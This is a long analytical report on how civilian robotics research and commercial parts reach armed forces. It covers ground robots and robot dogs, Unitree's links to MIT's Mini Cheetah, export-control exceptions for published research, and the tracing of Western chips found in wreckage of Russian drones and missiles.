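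It is hard to tell how many ground robots Russia has. StateWatch estimates that Russia makes hundreds a year and that they account for about 0.2% of its military supply. Ukrainian officials say their forces hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff's tally since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November, as Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The two Ukrainian figures may measure different things, such as hits and confirmed losses. Even the lower one is hard to reconcile with an output of hundreds a year. Russia's defence minister said in 2025 that the army had received several hundred in 2024 and planned to receive about ten times as many in 2025. If the army received that many, StateWatch's estimate is too low.

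Few of these machines fight. Tencore, a Ukrainian maker that has delivered more than 4,000, said in July that only "a very small number" had combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*). In the best-known combat case, in July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade used only aerial drones and ground robots to take a fortified position, and its defenders surrendered. When Ukraine sent 28 armed robots towards Russian lines in the autumn of 2026, Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) predicts that ground robots will have their greatest effect in support roles for the near future, which fits the mission counts.

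### Warehouse robots in depots and convoys

Warehouses had large fleets of cargo robots well before the Ukrainian army did. The older kind, the automated guided vehicle, follows markers installed in the building, such as magnetic tape, printed floor codes, or reflectors that the vehicle detects with a laser. The newer kind, the autonomous mobile robot, usually carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Someone first drives the robot around to record a map. The robot then finds its position by comparing each new scan with the map, tracks its movement between scans by counting wheel turns, and steers around obstacles that the map doesn't show.

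A central program assigns each job to a robot, plans a route and reserves stretches of floor so that robots don't meet head-on. INFORMS's *O.R. Optimization Algorithms Drive Unmanned Warehouse Robots to Work* describes such software at the Chinese retailer JD.com, where one warehouse can handle over 1.3 million orders a day in peak season. The program needs constant updates from every robot. At a JD.com warehouse in Changsha, more than 100 robots share 6,600 square metres and send in their barcode readings and motor data. The company moved them to a private 5G network in 2022 because Wi-Fi caused problems, according to ABI Research's *AI-LINK Network Runs JD.com's AGVs over Private 5G Network*.

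There are few documented military uses, and most are pilots. In November 2024 the US Army's depot in Corpus Christi, Texas, was preparing to test a robot that would carry repair parts between work centres. The robot came from Mobile Industrial Robots, which supplies ordinary factories (Adame, *CCAD conducts Autonomous Mobile Robot pilot*, U.S. Army, 2024). A Marine Corps warehouse in Albany, Georgia, has gone further, and runs laser-guided vehicles and narrow-aisle forklifts over a private 5G network (Williams, *5G Networks and the Smart Warehouse System*, 2025). The trade site Private LTE and 5G reports 65% faster movement of goods and 55% lower labour costs, but these figures appear to come from the network's supplier.

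In January 2026, the US Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the military's main distribution centres, was still testing ways to map its warehouses and find its stock. *DLA showcases tech to modernize military logistics* (Heyer, 2026) describes a lidar backpack that an employee carries through the aisles. Defense Logistics Agency staff report that the agency has also used civilian delivery robots to bring food to tables.

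In China, JD.com's logistics arm said in 2021 that it handled more than 60% of orders on the army's online procurement site, according to Defense One's *Inside China's nascent, AI-powered military logistics system* (2025). JD.com has large robot fleets, but this figure does not show that its robots work in army depots. The Chinese army has also shown a tracked carrier, the Mule-200, and practised resupply with cargo drones.

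The evidence on convoys is mostly contracts and development programmes. Army Technology quotes an executive of the American firm Robotic Research on its work for two US Army programmes for self-driving supply vehicles. The firm also offered the Defense Logistics Agency a kit that turns commercial tow vehicles into unmanned warehouse tugs. According to Janes, the German firm Quantum Systems has a contract to supply Ukraine's National Guard with unmanned Zetros trucks but has given no delivery dates. There is hardly any public record of such robots in military ports. This may be partly because a depot orders a warehouse robot just as a factory would, and few journalists would notice.

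Warehouse robots are poorly suited to the front. They need flat floors, and even robots made for the Ukrainian army get stuck in the mud after rain, according to the 115th Brigade's engineers. A warehouse map stays accurate because walls and shelves don't move, but shelling changes the landscape. The enemy also jams the radio links that a central program would need. The fleets are too mixed as well, with about 200 models in Ukraine by soldiers' estimates. The 93rd Brigade designed its own control board so that its robots would share at least some electronics.

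Laser mapping is nevertheless now used outdoors. In November 2026 Ukraine's National Guard showed a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres without anyone steering. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that troops had scanned the route in advance to build the map, and that the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones during the drive. Warehouse robots navigate on the same principle, though the software may have a different origin. A drawback is that crews are tempted to reuse a scanned route. Kushniarou has seen operators take the same route for half a year, which makes it easy for Russian drone pilots to wait for them.

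Tencore reported a longer mission in December, in which its software drove robots along a 17-hour front-line route. The company calls it a world first, but Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that in an interview three weeks earlier, Tencore had said only "maybe" about its first combat mission with the system.

### Robot dogs on exercise

In May 2024 the Chinese army took two robot dogs to Golden Dragon, its annual exercise with Cambodia. The smaller weighed about 15 kilograms, ran for two to four hours on a charge and sent video back to a command post. The larger weighed about 50 kilograms and carried a gun. Chinese state television said the smaller one could plan its own route and avoid obstacles, but Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* cites a state newspaper's report that soldiers controlled it remotely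 in the demonstration. According to Martina, the Unitree robots in state television's army footage include the Go2 and a modified model from the larger B1 series that fires a mounted rifle. Unitree signed a pledge in 2022 not to arm its robots and says its products are for civilian use.

The most detailed list of sightings, in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026), covers China's Western Theatre Command, which faces India across the Himalayas. It has nine entries from September 2024 to April 2026. In a January 2025 exercise, robot dogs carried supplies over a road assumed to be sabotaged. That March, Unitree Go2s did reconnaissance and supply work alongside armed "Robot Wolves", a heavier military type. In July, a robot dog scouted a mock enemy barracks at 5,300 metres. In April 2026, troops tested a robot dog carrying a loudspeaker weapon meant to drive people out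 of hiding.

Younten's list supports the claim that every major formation in the command has trained with the robots, but not Younten's conclusion that they are now standing doctrine throughout it. Seven of the nine entries are exercises, one is a field evaluation and one is a media report of plans. All the primary sources are Chinese state media or official army accounts, which have an interest in impressing India. It is also sometimes unclear which model was used. For the January 2025 exercise, Younten's table lists the Go2, but the text describes a B1-class robot carrying 25 to 40 kilograms, which would be a heavy load for the 15-kilogram Go2. The article also cites evidence that many ordinary Chinese units lack the skill and confidence to use such systems, and gives battery life as less than five hours.

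Videos of the Go2 and the Robot Wolf both circulate as "Chinese robot dogs", which makes civilian products look like a larger share of military robot dogs than they are. The Go2 used in exercises is a consumer product, while the Wolf is made by another Chinese company and was designed to carry weapons.

The US Marines' rocket-launcher test with a Unitree Go1 in September 2023 was also an exercise. It was meant to allow firing from a distance. Earlier that month the US Army had obtained a waiver from rules that favour American products to buy two Go2s, on the grounds that US manufacturers could not supply enough robots of satisfactory quality. Martina could not establish whether the Army bought them.

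American forces buy robot dogs mostly from Ghost Robotics, which designs for the military. The company has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 model, mainly to military and government customers for surveillance and search, at $165,000 or more each. By comparison, Unitree sold over 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025 alone. India placed about 100 robot dogs in high-altitude border areas in 2024 for surveillance and supply. These purchases suggest that unarmed patrol is the closest robot dogs have come to routine military use. Martina concludes that armies have yet to deploy walking robots widely on the battlefield.

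### Two humanoids in Ukraine

In February 2026 the American company Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine for a trial that the US government supported. The robots stand about 175 centimetres tall and weigh around 80 kilograms. They mainly carried ammunition and supplies to positions under fire, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026).

Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026), citing a CNBC report, lists basic limits that the trial exposed. A Phantom can carry only about 20 kilograms, is not waterproof, and has too little battery life for large-scale use. It costs about $150,000, enough to buy 27 of Khartia's wheeled robots, and its roughly 20 motors all have to work reliably. Legs could help on stairs or in a trench, where wheels struggle, but the published accounts give no mission count or failure rate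 that would show whether they did.

Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the trial had shown the robots' potential for dangerous supply work. The company also has $24 million in US government research contracts to test robots in inspection, supply and weapons-related tasks for the Army, Navy and Air Force. RBC-Ukraine describes these contracts as a result of the trial, but Militarnyi reports that Foundation had already received the money and hopes the trial will lead to further work. Foundation planned to send an improved model with twice the payload to Ukraine by the end of 2026.

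The Phantom differs from the Mavic because Foundation designed it with combat in mind. Its links to civilian robotics are the wider technology of humanoid robots and the company's plan to build military and industrial versions in a single production drive of up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027. That is a very ambitious figure for a company that had sent two robots to the front.

### Why ground robots moved more slowly than drones

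| Machine | Early documented military use | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Camera drone | 2014, Donbas | Routine use by both armies in 2022 |
| FPV attack drone | Early 2023, Ukraine | Routine use by both armies within a year |
| Wheeled or tracked robot | January 2017, Donbas | Routine supply work in Ukraine by 2026 |
| Unitree robot dog | September 2023, US exercise | Exercises and demonstrations |
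| Humanoid robot | February 2026, Ukraine | Trial with two robots |

Ground robots took about three years to go from the first hoverboard conversions to tens of thousands of missions a month, while FPV drones reached production in the hundreds of thousands in about a year. One reason is that a Mavic drone was ready to fly out of the box, but no shop sold a cargo robot for muddy fields. Ukrainian units had to build the chassis, controls and satellite link before they could learn to use the machine.

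Maintenance was another obstacle. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says interest in the early robots faded because they were of poor quality, nobody trained the crews, and there were no spare parts to fix breakdowns. Workshops are still short of welders, mechanics and radio technicians. Soldiers and makers mostly attribute delays to tax, money, training and repairs. They mention Chinese parts mainly as a risk, since a unit that relies on one or two makers can be left without robots if a shipment fails to arrive.

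Higher part prices should also affect ground robots less than FPV drones. If motors cost three times as much, the $500 drone from the earlier example would cost $120 more, and the army loses it on its first successful strike. If a cargo robot's price rose by $500 and it survived 20 trips, each trip would cost $25 more. A shortage of parts is more dangerous than higher prices, because the robot needs repairs to make those trips, and a soldier of the 93rd Brigade already calls its access to spare parts "critical".

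## The paper trail from published robotics research to armies

Knowledge of how to build a walking robot travels in theses, articles and design files. Unlike a shipment of motors, these leave no customs record, so anyone tracing the knowledge has to use other documents. Citations show what an engineer had read, and funding notes show who paid for the work. Purchase records and share prospectuses give some idea of who bought the product. The best-documented case is the robot dog, whose trail runs from a US Army research programme to Unitree's robots on exercise with Chinese troops.

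### From Army funding to a $300 actuator

The Army Research Laboratory's Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance ran from 2010 to 2020. Its members included MIT, the University of Pennsylvania, Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, and General Dynamics Land Systems, which builds the Abrams tank. Martina used documents and interviews to reconstruct what followed. The interviewees included researchers and Jaret Riddick, who had overseen the programme for the Army.

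Much of the work concerned the joints. An electric motor spins fast but has little torque, or turning force, so builders of legged robots usually put a gearbox between the motor and the leg, with a ratio between 20:1 and 300:1. The gearbox multiplies the torque, but it also makes the motor much harder to turn from the outside. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, resists changes in speed, and at the joint this resistance grows with the square of the gear ratio. With a 100:1 gearbox, a foot that hits a stone works against 10,000 times the rotor's inertia. The gear teeth take the shock, and little of it reaches the motor.

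*Design Principles for a Family of Direct-Drive Legged Robots* (Kenneally, De and Koditschek, 2016) describes Minitaur, a University of Pennsylvania robot with no gearboxes, in which two motors turn each leg directly. Martina describes the change as doing away with heavy central gearboxes and placing the motors in the legs. Without a gearbox, the robot can work out the force on a foot from the motor current, with no separate sensor, and react within milliseconds. But motors made up about 40% of Minitaur's mass, compared with 24% in MIT's Cheetah, and they wasted a lot of energy as heat. The paper's funding note lists the Army alliance and a Canadian research council. This note is the strongest documentary link between the Army's money and the later robot dogs.

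MIT's Cheetah robots, partly funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, used custom motors with low gear ratios and were very expensive. *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (Katz, 2018) describes a cheap version of the same kind of joint. Katz took the core of a $60 to $90 motor made for large hobby drones and added a 6:1 gear, which increased the rotor's inertia at the joint only 36-fold. The parts for each actuator cost about $300, between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of a Cheetah actuator. Twelve of Katz's actuators drove Mini Cheetah, a 9-kilogram robot that could do a backflip and whose hardware cost less in total than a single Cheetah actuator. The drone industry thus helped to create the cheap robot dog, because its factories were already making strong, flat motors in huge numbers.

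The thesis is almost a construction manual. Katz lists part numbers for the gears, links to the circuit-board files and firmware, and explains how a redesigned housing allowed cheap machine shops to produce gearboxes that didn't jam. He wrote that "very little is novel" about the work at a fundamental level and hoped that documenting it would help the approach spread. He also cites the article on Minitaur, whose motor closely resembles his own, but he names no funder in his acknowledgements. The evidence linking Army money to Mini Cheetah is therefore MIT's membership of the alliance and what the researchers told Martina.

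### Copies and resemblances

Chinese companies were selling copies of the actuator online within six months of the thesis, and copies of the whole robot six months after that, Katz wrote in his blog post *Mini Cheetah Clone Teardown* (2022), calling this "a dream outcome for the project". He bought one of the robots through a contact at the Shenzhen company Dogotix and took it apart. Like his own robot, it had squash balls for feet and the same STM32 processor on the motor board. Its upper leg consisted of three pieces. Katz had designed it that way for an earlier experiment and simplified it on later robots, so an engineer working independently would have had little reason to choose it. The manufacturer had improved the robot by casting the main parts in moulds and adding a cheap magnetic sensor, which removed the need to start the robot with its legs in a fixed position.

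Hackaday covered a Chinese-made Mini Cheetah in *MIT Mini Cheetah Made and Improved in China* (2019). One reader pointed out in the comments that MIT had put the control software online under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and sell it.

The evidence against Unitree is weaker than the evidence against the sellers of these copies. Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go series were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's "to the millimeter". Joao Ramos, who worked in the same laboratory, says Unitree copied the shape, structure and design, but gives the company full credit for turning them into a product it could mass-produce. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, cited MIT's earlier Cheetah work in his 2016 master's thesis at Shanghai University and called the laboratory's contributions "pioneering". He also referred to the Minitaur article and suggested his findings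 could have uses in defence, security, the home and education. Unitree says on its website that it independently developed its robots' motors, gears, controllers and some of their sensors.

The dates partly support Unitree. 钛媒体's *王兴兴的2016*, an article on a Chinese technology site, quotes a March 2016 post in which Wang describes XDog, the all-electric robot dog he had built as a student. XDog came two years before Katz's thesis, so it cannot be a copy of Mini Cheetah, although Wang had clearly read the American work that preceded both. The Go robots, however, came later. Some resemblance would be natural without copying, because Kenneally and colleagues show that a motor's radius limits how long a leg can usefully be, and engineers who start from similar drone motors will arrive at similar proportions. This would hardly explain a match to the millimetre. Someone could settle the question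 by dismantling an early Go robot, as Katz did the Dogotix copy, or by examining Unitree's dated drawings.

Even if Unitree copied the design, that would not be theft. Martina found nothing underhanded in Unitree's use of the research, because the Army programme had published its findings for others to build on.

### University buyers

The least documented step is how Unitree's robots reached the Chinese army. State television has shown Unitree robots, some of them armed, with troops, but Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the military. In July 2025 the investigative firm Kharon reported that it was still unclear how the army had obtained the robots. Its researchers searched procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 for an indirect route, and most of what they found concerned universities.

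Nearly 30 Chinese universities and other institutions bought Unitree products over five years, according to the Chinese news outlet WallStreetCN. Kharon found that at least eight of the university customers hold licences for classified defence research and manufacturing, and at least five are on US or Canadian export-control lists. Two are among the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities that supply China's arms industry with graduates and research. One, Harbin Institute of Technology, has been on the US Entity List since 2020 because it sought American technology for missile programmes. American exporters need a licence to supply anyone on that list.

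In paperwork from December 2022, North University of China, a centre of weapons research, gave "weapon science and technology" as its reason for buying from Unitree. This is the most direct evidence in the procurement data, but the phrase is also the name of an official degree subject in China, so the document may show only which department wanted the robot, not how it was used. The largest order that Kharon describes came from Tongji University in Shanghai, which spent $1.15 million in March 2025 on Unitree products, including ten humanoids. Tongji has bid for army contracts but said the robots were for research and student training.

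The clearest example of campus work leading to a weapon comes from a vocational college in Chongqing. In July 2025 it posted footage of an exercise with two armed Unitree robot dogs, which state media said students, teachers and a military training team had developed together. But a demonstration on an athletics field doesn't show that the college supplies the army. Universities everywhere buy cheap robot dogs for teaching, and large technical universities have civilian as well as military departments.

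Tenders from the army also need careful reading. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed Chinese procurement notices and patents for signs that the army was using Huawei chips and AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters could not verify all the tenders collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A tender shows what somebody asked for, but other evidence is usually needed to show whether a supplier delivered it and soldiers used it. That evidence has become scarcer because in March 2025 Beijing restricted what people may publish about the military. Austin Wang of RAND told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose the army's use of its robots even if it knew the details.

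In April 2026 Kharon linked Unitree to the maker of the armed Robot Wolf through a Hangzhou data company. Unitree had released a firefighting robot dog with the company, which had signed a cooperation agreement with the Wolf's maker a month earlier. These links don't show that Unitree supplied the Wolf's maker with a part, a design or advice.

### Incentives instead of orders

Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, largely accepts this and regards it as the real problem. On Sun's account, nobody has to order a Chinese robot maker to work for the army. The state gives promising companies titles that bring tax relief and cheap finance. The companies sell to anyone who buys through normal channels, including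 universities that do weapons research, and their founders accept seats on official committees. Each decision makes commercial sense, and together they bring the company's products within the army's reach.

Sun's evidence comes largely from the prospectus that Unitree published in March 2026 before selling shares in Shanghai. Unitree received 75.9 million yuan ($10.6 million) in tax incentives in the first nine months of 2025, and 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in that period came from research and education customers. Sun doesn't say what share of that revenue came from Chinese universities. In November 2025 the industry ministry made Wang vice chair of a new committee on humanoid robot standards. The committee's members include a research institute of a state defence conglomerate and several of the Seven Sons.

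The tax relief is the weakest part of the argument. It came to about 6.6% of the 1.15 billion yuan in revenue that Kharon reports for the same nine months, and companies qualify through their technology and research spending. It helps explain why Unitree grew, but not why the army got its robots. The university sales are better evidence. Sun also found no mention of the military in the prospectus and concludes that "the absence is itself the evidence". But a company with no military business would leave it out too, so the omission doesn't show whether Unitree has any. Sun examines one company in detail, and a stronger test would compare many Chinese robot makers to see whether those with more state support turn up more often in military use.

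If Sun is right, blacklisting individual companies comes too late, because others will be following the same path. The United States also uses money to steer civilian engineers towards defence, as the Army alliance did. Sun thinks the difference is timing, because American agencies mostly fund particular projects or buy from established companies, while Chinese companies receive support automatically as they grow.

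### Robot arms and general-purpose models

Armies would also like robots that can use their hands, for example to load ammunition, open doors or make a bomb safe. Roboticists call this manipulation. An ordinary factory arm repeats a programmed movement and fails if the object has shifted. A robot with learned control acquires the movement through training instead. In the most common method, a person steers the arm through the task, often by moving a second arm that it copies, while cameras and joint sensors record the task. After dozens or hundreds of repetitions, a neural network learns to predict what the person would do next from the current picture and joint positions. Another method has a program practise in a simulator, where it tries millions of variations and keeps what works.

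Robot arms and legs can share some of the same hardware. In his thesis, Katz linked two of his robot's legs so that they worked as a pair of arms. Each followed the other's movements, with updates 1,000 times a second, and the operator could feel through one arm what the other touched.

A general-purpose robot model extends learned control from one task to many. Developers train a large network on recordings from many kinds of robot, usually starting with a model that has already learned from images and text. The trained model takes a camera picture and a written instruction, such as "put the box on the shelf", and produces the next short stretch of movement. Users can often adapt it to a new task with far fewer recordings than training from scratch would need. If the developer releases the model, a military laboratory could adapt it without the developer knowing.

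Reliability is the main obstacle. If an arm completes each step correctly 95% of the time, a ten-step job succeeds only about 60% of the time. A small slip can also put the arm in a position that never occurred in its recordings, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Mud, smoke and changing light make unfamiliar situations more common.

Two days after Beijing's humanoid robot games ended in August 2026, the Chinese army's official newspaper urged researchers to bring laboratory technology to military training grounds faster, according to a Reuters investigation that Asharq Al-Awsat published as *From Dance Floor to War* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, patents, studies and other documents, and Humanoid.guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots* summarises the findings. Chinese research on military humanoids increased during 2025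 and 2026 and covers perception, skilled use of the hands, training data and operations alongside troops. Reuters found no evidence that an operational unit had received an armed humanoid, and current models remain unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

In *正听丨别有用心，美造谣中国打造机器人大军* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily* whose title accuses the US of inventing a Chinese robot army, Zhang Mengran argued that Reuters had combined public tenders, academic papers and patents to make it look as if China were preparing for war. Zhang is right that these documents don't show deployment, but they do show that military bodies are spending money on the subject, which the commentary plays down as preliminary research. It also quotes an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank usually critical of Beijing, who thinks humanoids might become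 practical on the battlefield in five to ten years.

Zhang's main counter-example is Foundation, an American company whose two Phantom humanoids carried supplies in Ukraine. Its US military contracts include weapons-related tests. According to a *Time* report that Zhang cites, the Marines were also preparing to teach the Phantom to breach doors with explosives, which requires far more dexterity than carrying boxes. The US Army also ran a competition in 2026 to explore what humanoids could do for it. In *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, Terrill (2026) introduced the event by saying that mass production of "Terminators" was still a long way off.

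According to public records, military work on robotic manipulation has reached research contracts, competitions and trials. It is hard to tell how much of this work builds on published civilian models. Wang's thesis cites MIT because academic authors cite their sources, but an engineer who adapts a downloaded robot model for an army has no such obligation, and a tender for a "dexterous hand" need not name the software behind it.

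### Why export law leaves published research alone

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, which govern dual-use items, an engineer who emails unpublished drawings of a controlled part to a foreign company may need a licence. But the regulations exclude information that is already public and fundamental research, meaning work in science or engineering whose results researchers normally publish, provided they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. The separate US rules on weapons contain similar exceptions, as do the European Union's dual-use regulation and the control lists that about 40 countries coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

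The American policy dates from a 1985 directive by President Ronald Reagan, which made classification the government's tool for keeping research secret and left unclassified fundamental research as unrestricted as possible. Licensing is impractical for published research, because an officer decides whether a particular buyer may receive an item, and a thesis on a public website has no particular buyer. Constitutional protection of speech would also make a ban on publication difficult to defend in American courts.

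The exception covers information but not machines built from it. It protected Katz's thesis and design files, but a shipment of actuators would have been subject to the ordinary rules for goods. Those rules might not have stopped the shipment, since a $300 joint made from a hobby motor is unlikely to be on a control list. If the Army had wanted to keep the designs in the country, its best opportunity was the funding agreement. It could have classified the work or reserved the right to block publication, and the researchers would then have lost the exception.

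### Would secrecy have helped?

The episode offers some support for restricting publication. American military agencies helped pay for the research, and a rival's army now trains with robots that resemble the ones it produced. Katz had already worked out which machining errors made the gearboxes jam, so anyone who copied his design could skip that work. Delaying publication by even a year or two might have given American companies a head start. Under a partial restriction, researchers could publish their measurements and principles but withhold the drawings and firmware.

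The researchers whom Martina interviewed want the government to help companies turn research into products, and do not think publication was the problem. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, says that the country needs capital, factories, skilled workers and suppliers to do this. Katz decided against manufacturing his actuators because he expected no market for them, so a head start would have helped him little. He also thinks that robotics "has advanced a lot because of the availability of actuators", including those whose prices Chinese companies brought down. The Army Research Laboratory also defended publication as important to scientific progress.

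These researchers have a stake in the question. Academics build careers on publishing, and Gavin Kenneally, who led the Minitaur work, founded Ghost Robotics, which competes with Unitree and would gain from state support for American manufacturers. But the dates support their argument, because Wang had built a robot dog before Katz wrote his thesis. Withholding the thesis could therefore have delayed Unitree only partly. To keep the earlier ideas from Wang, the funders would have had to restrict the Minitaur article and MIT's Cheetah papers, which Katz also relied on.

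Their argument is less convincing for trained robot models. Copying Mini Cheetah still took moulds, motors and a workshop, and Unitree's lead came largely from the suppliers around its base in Hangzhou. A trained model can be downloaded complete, so its user needs a robot, a computer and some recordings of the new task, but no factory to reproduce the model. Its developers can publish the method but withhold the trained network, which would slow a military user more than leaving a few drawings out of a thesis.

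## Recovered weapons: which civilian parts they contain and why control lists missed them

Bought parts are easier to trace than an adapted published design, which leaves little sign in the finished machine. Most chips carry their maker's name, and many carry a date. Investigators in Ukraine use these marks to work out where Russia's electronics come from and how long they take to arrive. They mostly examine missiles and one-way attack drones (which explode on their target) such as Iran's Shahed 136 and its Russian version, the Geran. Armies order these machines as weapons, but most of their electronics are ordinary commercial parts. Investigators have less to learn from opening small camera drones such as the Mavic, which are already known to be civilian products.

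### From the wreck to the seller

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. It published its wartime data in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. CAR wrote the first half, and David Hayes, an export-control specialist, wrote the second. CAR's teams photograph each weapon where they find it, note the date and place, and record every legible marking on its parts. Since February 2022 they have inspected hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine and documented well over 12,000 components.

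Investigators next try to find out who sold the part. CAR's *A Case For Tracing* describes the trace request, a formal question to a manufacturer, supplier or licensing authority about when and where the item left its last authorised owner. WTTL, a trade newsletter, reports that CAR sends the maker all the markings and photographs and allows 28 days for a reply. If the maker can match the part to an order, it names the distributor that placed the order, and CAR then sends the distributor the same question. Packing lists and cargo papers can fill gaps. CAR issued more than 1,500 of these requests about weapons in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025. Many cheap parts have no serial number, so a maker may be able to say only which dealers bought that model in a given month.

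Ukraine's military intelligence agency does similar work and runs a public database, *Foreign components in weapons*, which listed 6,107 components from 208 weapons on 30 September 2026. Ukrainian officials use the finds to press allies for tighter sanctions, so they have a reason to publicise Western parts in particular. The EU and the US government fund CAR, which also depends on Ukraine for access to the wrecks.

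### What a production date can test

Chipmakers often print the year and week of manufacture on their parts as a four-digit code. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, describes a Ukrainian intelligence report on a jet-powered Geran-4 that came down near Kyiv in August 2026. A small diode with the markings of the American firm Vishay had the code 2607, which means the seventh week of 2026, in mid-February.

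The manufacturing date matters because the US and the EU restricted chip exports to Russia in 2022. A diode from 2019 could have been in a Russian warehouse when the war began, so finding it in a drone would not show whether the restrictions work. One from February 2026 must have got round them or come from a seller they don't bind. The date also shows that the diode reached Russia, through any middlemen, and was flown over Ukraine in a drone within six months of being made. Of nearly 100 foreign parts in the wreck, 12 had a readable date: seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024.

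CAR first found parts made after the invasion in a Russian weapon in March 2023, 13 months into the war. This proves that some parts got through, but the lack of earlier finds is not proof that the controls had been working. Sanctions may have held up new parts until then. It is just as possible that Russian factories were using up their stocks, or that parts which arrived in 2022 took until the next spring to turn up in a wreck that CAR could examine.

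Weapons also carry their own production codes, which showed that Kh-101 cruise missiles Russia fired at Kyiv in late 2022 were at most two months old. CAR concluded that Russia could still build guided missiles despite months of sanctions. It also took the short interval as a likely sign of strain in production and the supply of parts, and repeated this interpretation in *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* after seeing the same pattern a year later. Both conclusions can be true, because a country that fires missiles soon after making them can still produce them but probably has few in reserve. Neither indicates how many missiles Russia would have built without sanctions.

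The quickest case CAR describes involves a voltage converter made in the week of 9 to 15 January 2023. Investigators found it in an Iranian Shahed drone recovered in Ukraine on 22 April, about 14 weeks later, so Iran must have fitted it within three months. The case is better evidence of how fast Iran's suppliers work than of a failure of sanctions, as it is often described, because the converter came from a company in China, which Western export controls would not normally reach.

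### Drones and missiles compared

CAR analysed the origin of 3,211 parts from Russian weapons. In drones, 67.7% were foreign and 7.4% Russian, while in cruise and ballistic missiles 52.5% were foreign and 36.2% Russian. Investigators could not identify the rest, a quarter of the drone parts and 11% of the missile parts. Excluding these, the foreign share is about 90% for drones and 59% for missiles.

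Shahed-type drones depend most on foreign parts. CAR examined nearly 2,000 parts from 20 of them, documented between 2022 and 2024, and could identify the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those were foreign to both Russia and Iran. Nine were Russian and six were Iranian, including engines.

Ukrainian forces recovered a Kh-69, an air-launched cruise missile, after an attack near Kyiv in August 2024. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) could date 466 of its parts. Of those made in 2021, 29% were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023 and 94% of those made in 2024. Russian firms had made 30 of the 39 power transistors of one type in the missile's computer and thermal camera. Of its 71 voltage converters, only 20 were Russian and 37 were American.

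This is the best evidence from wreckage that the controls had some effect, since Russia seems to have replaced imports with its own parts once imports became harder to get. The figures exaggerate the change somewhat, because the missile left the factory between April and June 2024, and a Russian chip from that spring could reach the factory much faster than one that had to pass through dealers abroad. Foreign parts from 2023 had more time to arrive, but by CAR's percentages the missile contained only about two dozen of them, compared with about 210 Russian ones. This evidence comes from a single missile, however, and CAR had documented only three of the type.

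A Ukrainian comparison of Iskander ballistic missiles found a similar change. According to UNITED24 Media, one from 2025 had fewer American and European parts than one from 2022, and more from Russia and Belarus. The official who described the comparison called the local chips poor in quality but saw no effect on the missile's performance. Livingstone (2026), in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*, reports that dozens of American and European components are still in use. In July 2026, Euromaidan Press reported that 62 of the 140 foreign parts in another Russian missile were American.

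Missiles may be easier to build with Russian parts than Shaheds because established arms plants make missiles in small numbers and can afford an expensive domestic chip, while Shaheds have to be cheap and numerous. CAR cites an estimate that Russia's main factory for them, in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, made at least 4,700 Shaheds between January and August 2024.

CAR has found no direct evidence in the wreckage that Russia was stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts, as Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told the Senate in May 2022. Russia does use the kind of general-purpose chip that goes into appliances, but it can buy such chips new.

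### Finds from 2026

*Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives the results of official examinations of two new jet-powered models, a Geran-4 from August and a Geran-5 from September.

| Home country of the brand | Geran-4 | Geran-5 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76 | 81 |
| China | 10 | 11 |
| Taiwan | 7 | 11 |
| Germany | 3 | 4 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 3 |
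| Japan | 0 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
| Total foreign parts identified | 98 | 115 |

American parts are thus 78% of the foreign total in one drone and 70% in the other. The older, propeller-driven Geran-2 has moved much further towards Chinese parts, which Shumlianskyi says made up 65% of its foreign electronics by May 2026, though that figure is probably a year older. Kohanets, in *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine*, reported 60 to 65% from an earlier Ukrainian study of wreckage, apparently from May 2025.

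The count by brand also doesn't show who supplied Russia. Chinese firms build the flight computers of both new models specifically for the Alabuga factory, using boards that contain Western chips. An American processor may therefore have been shipped lawfully to a board maker in China and reached Russia inside a Chinese computer. Russia has done the opposite with engines, which it now assembles at Alabuga from Chinese parts instead of buying them complete.

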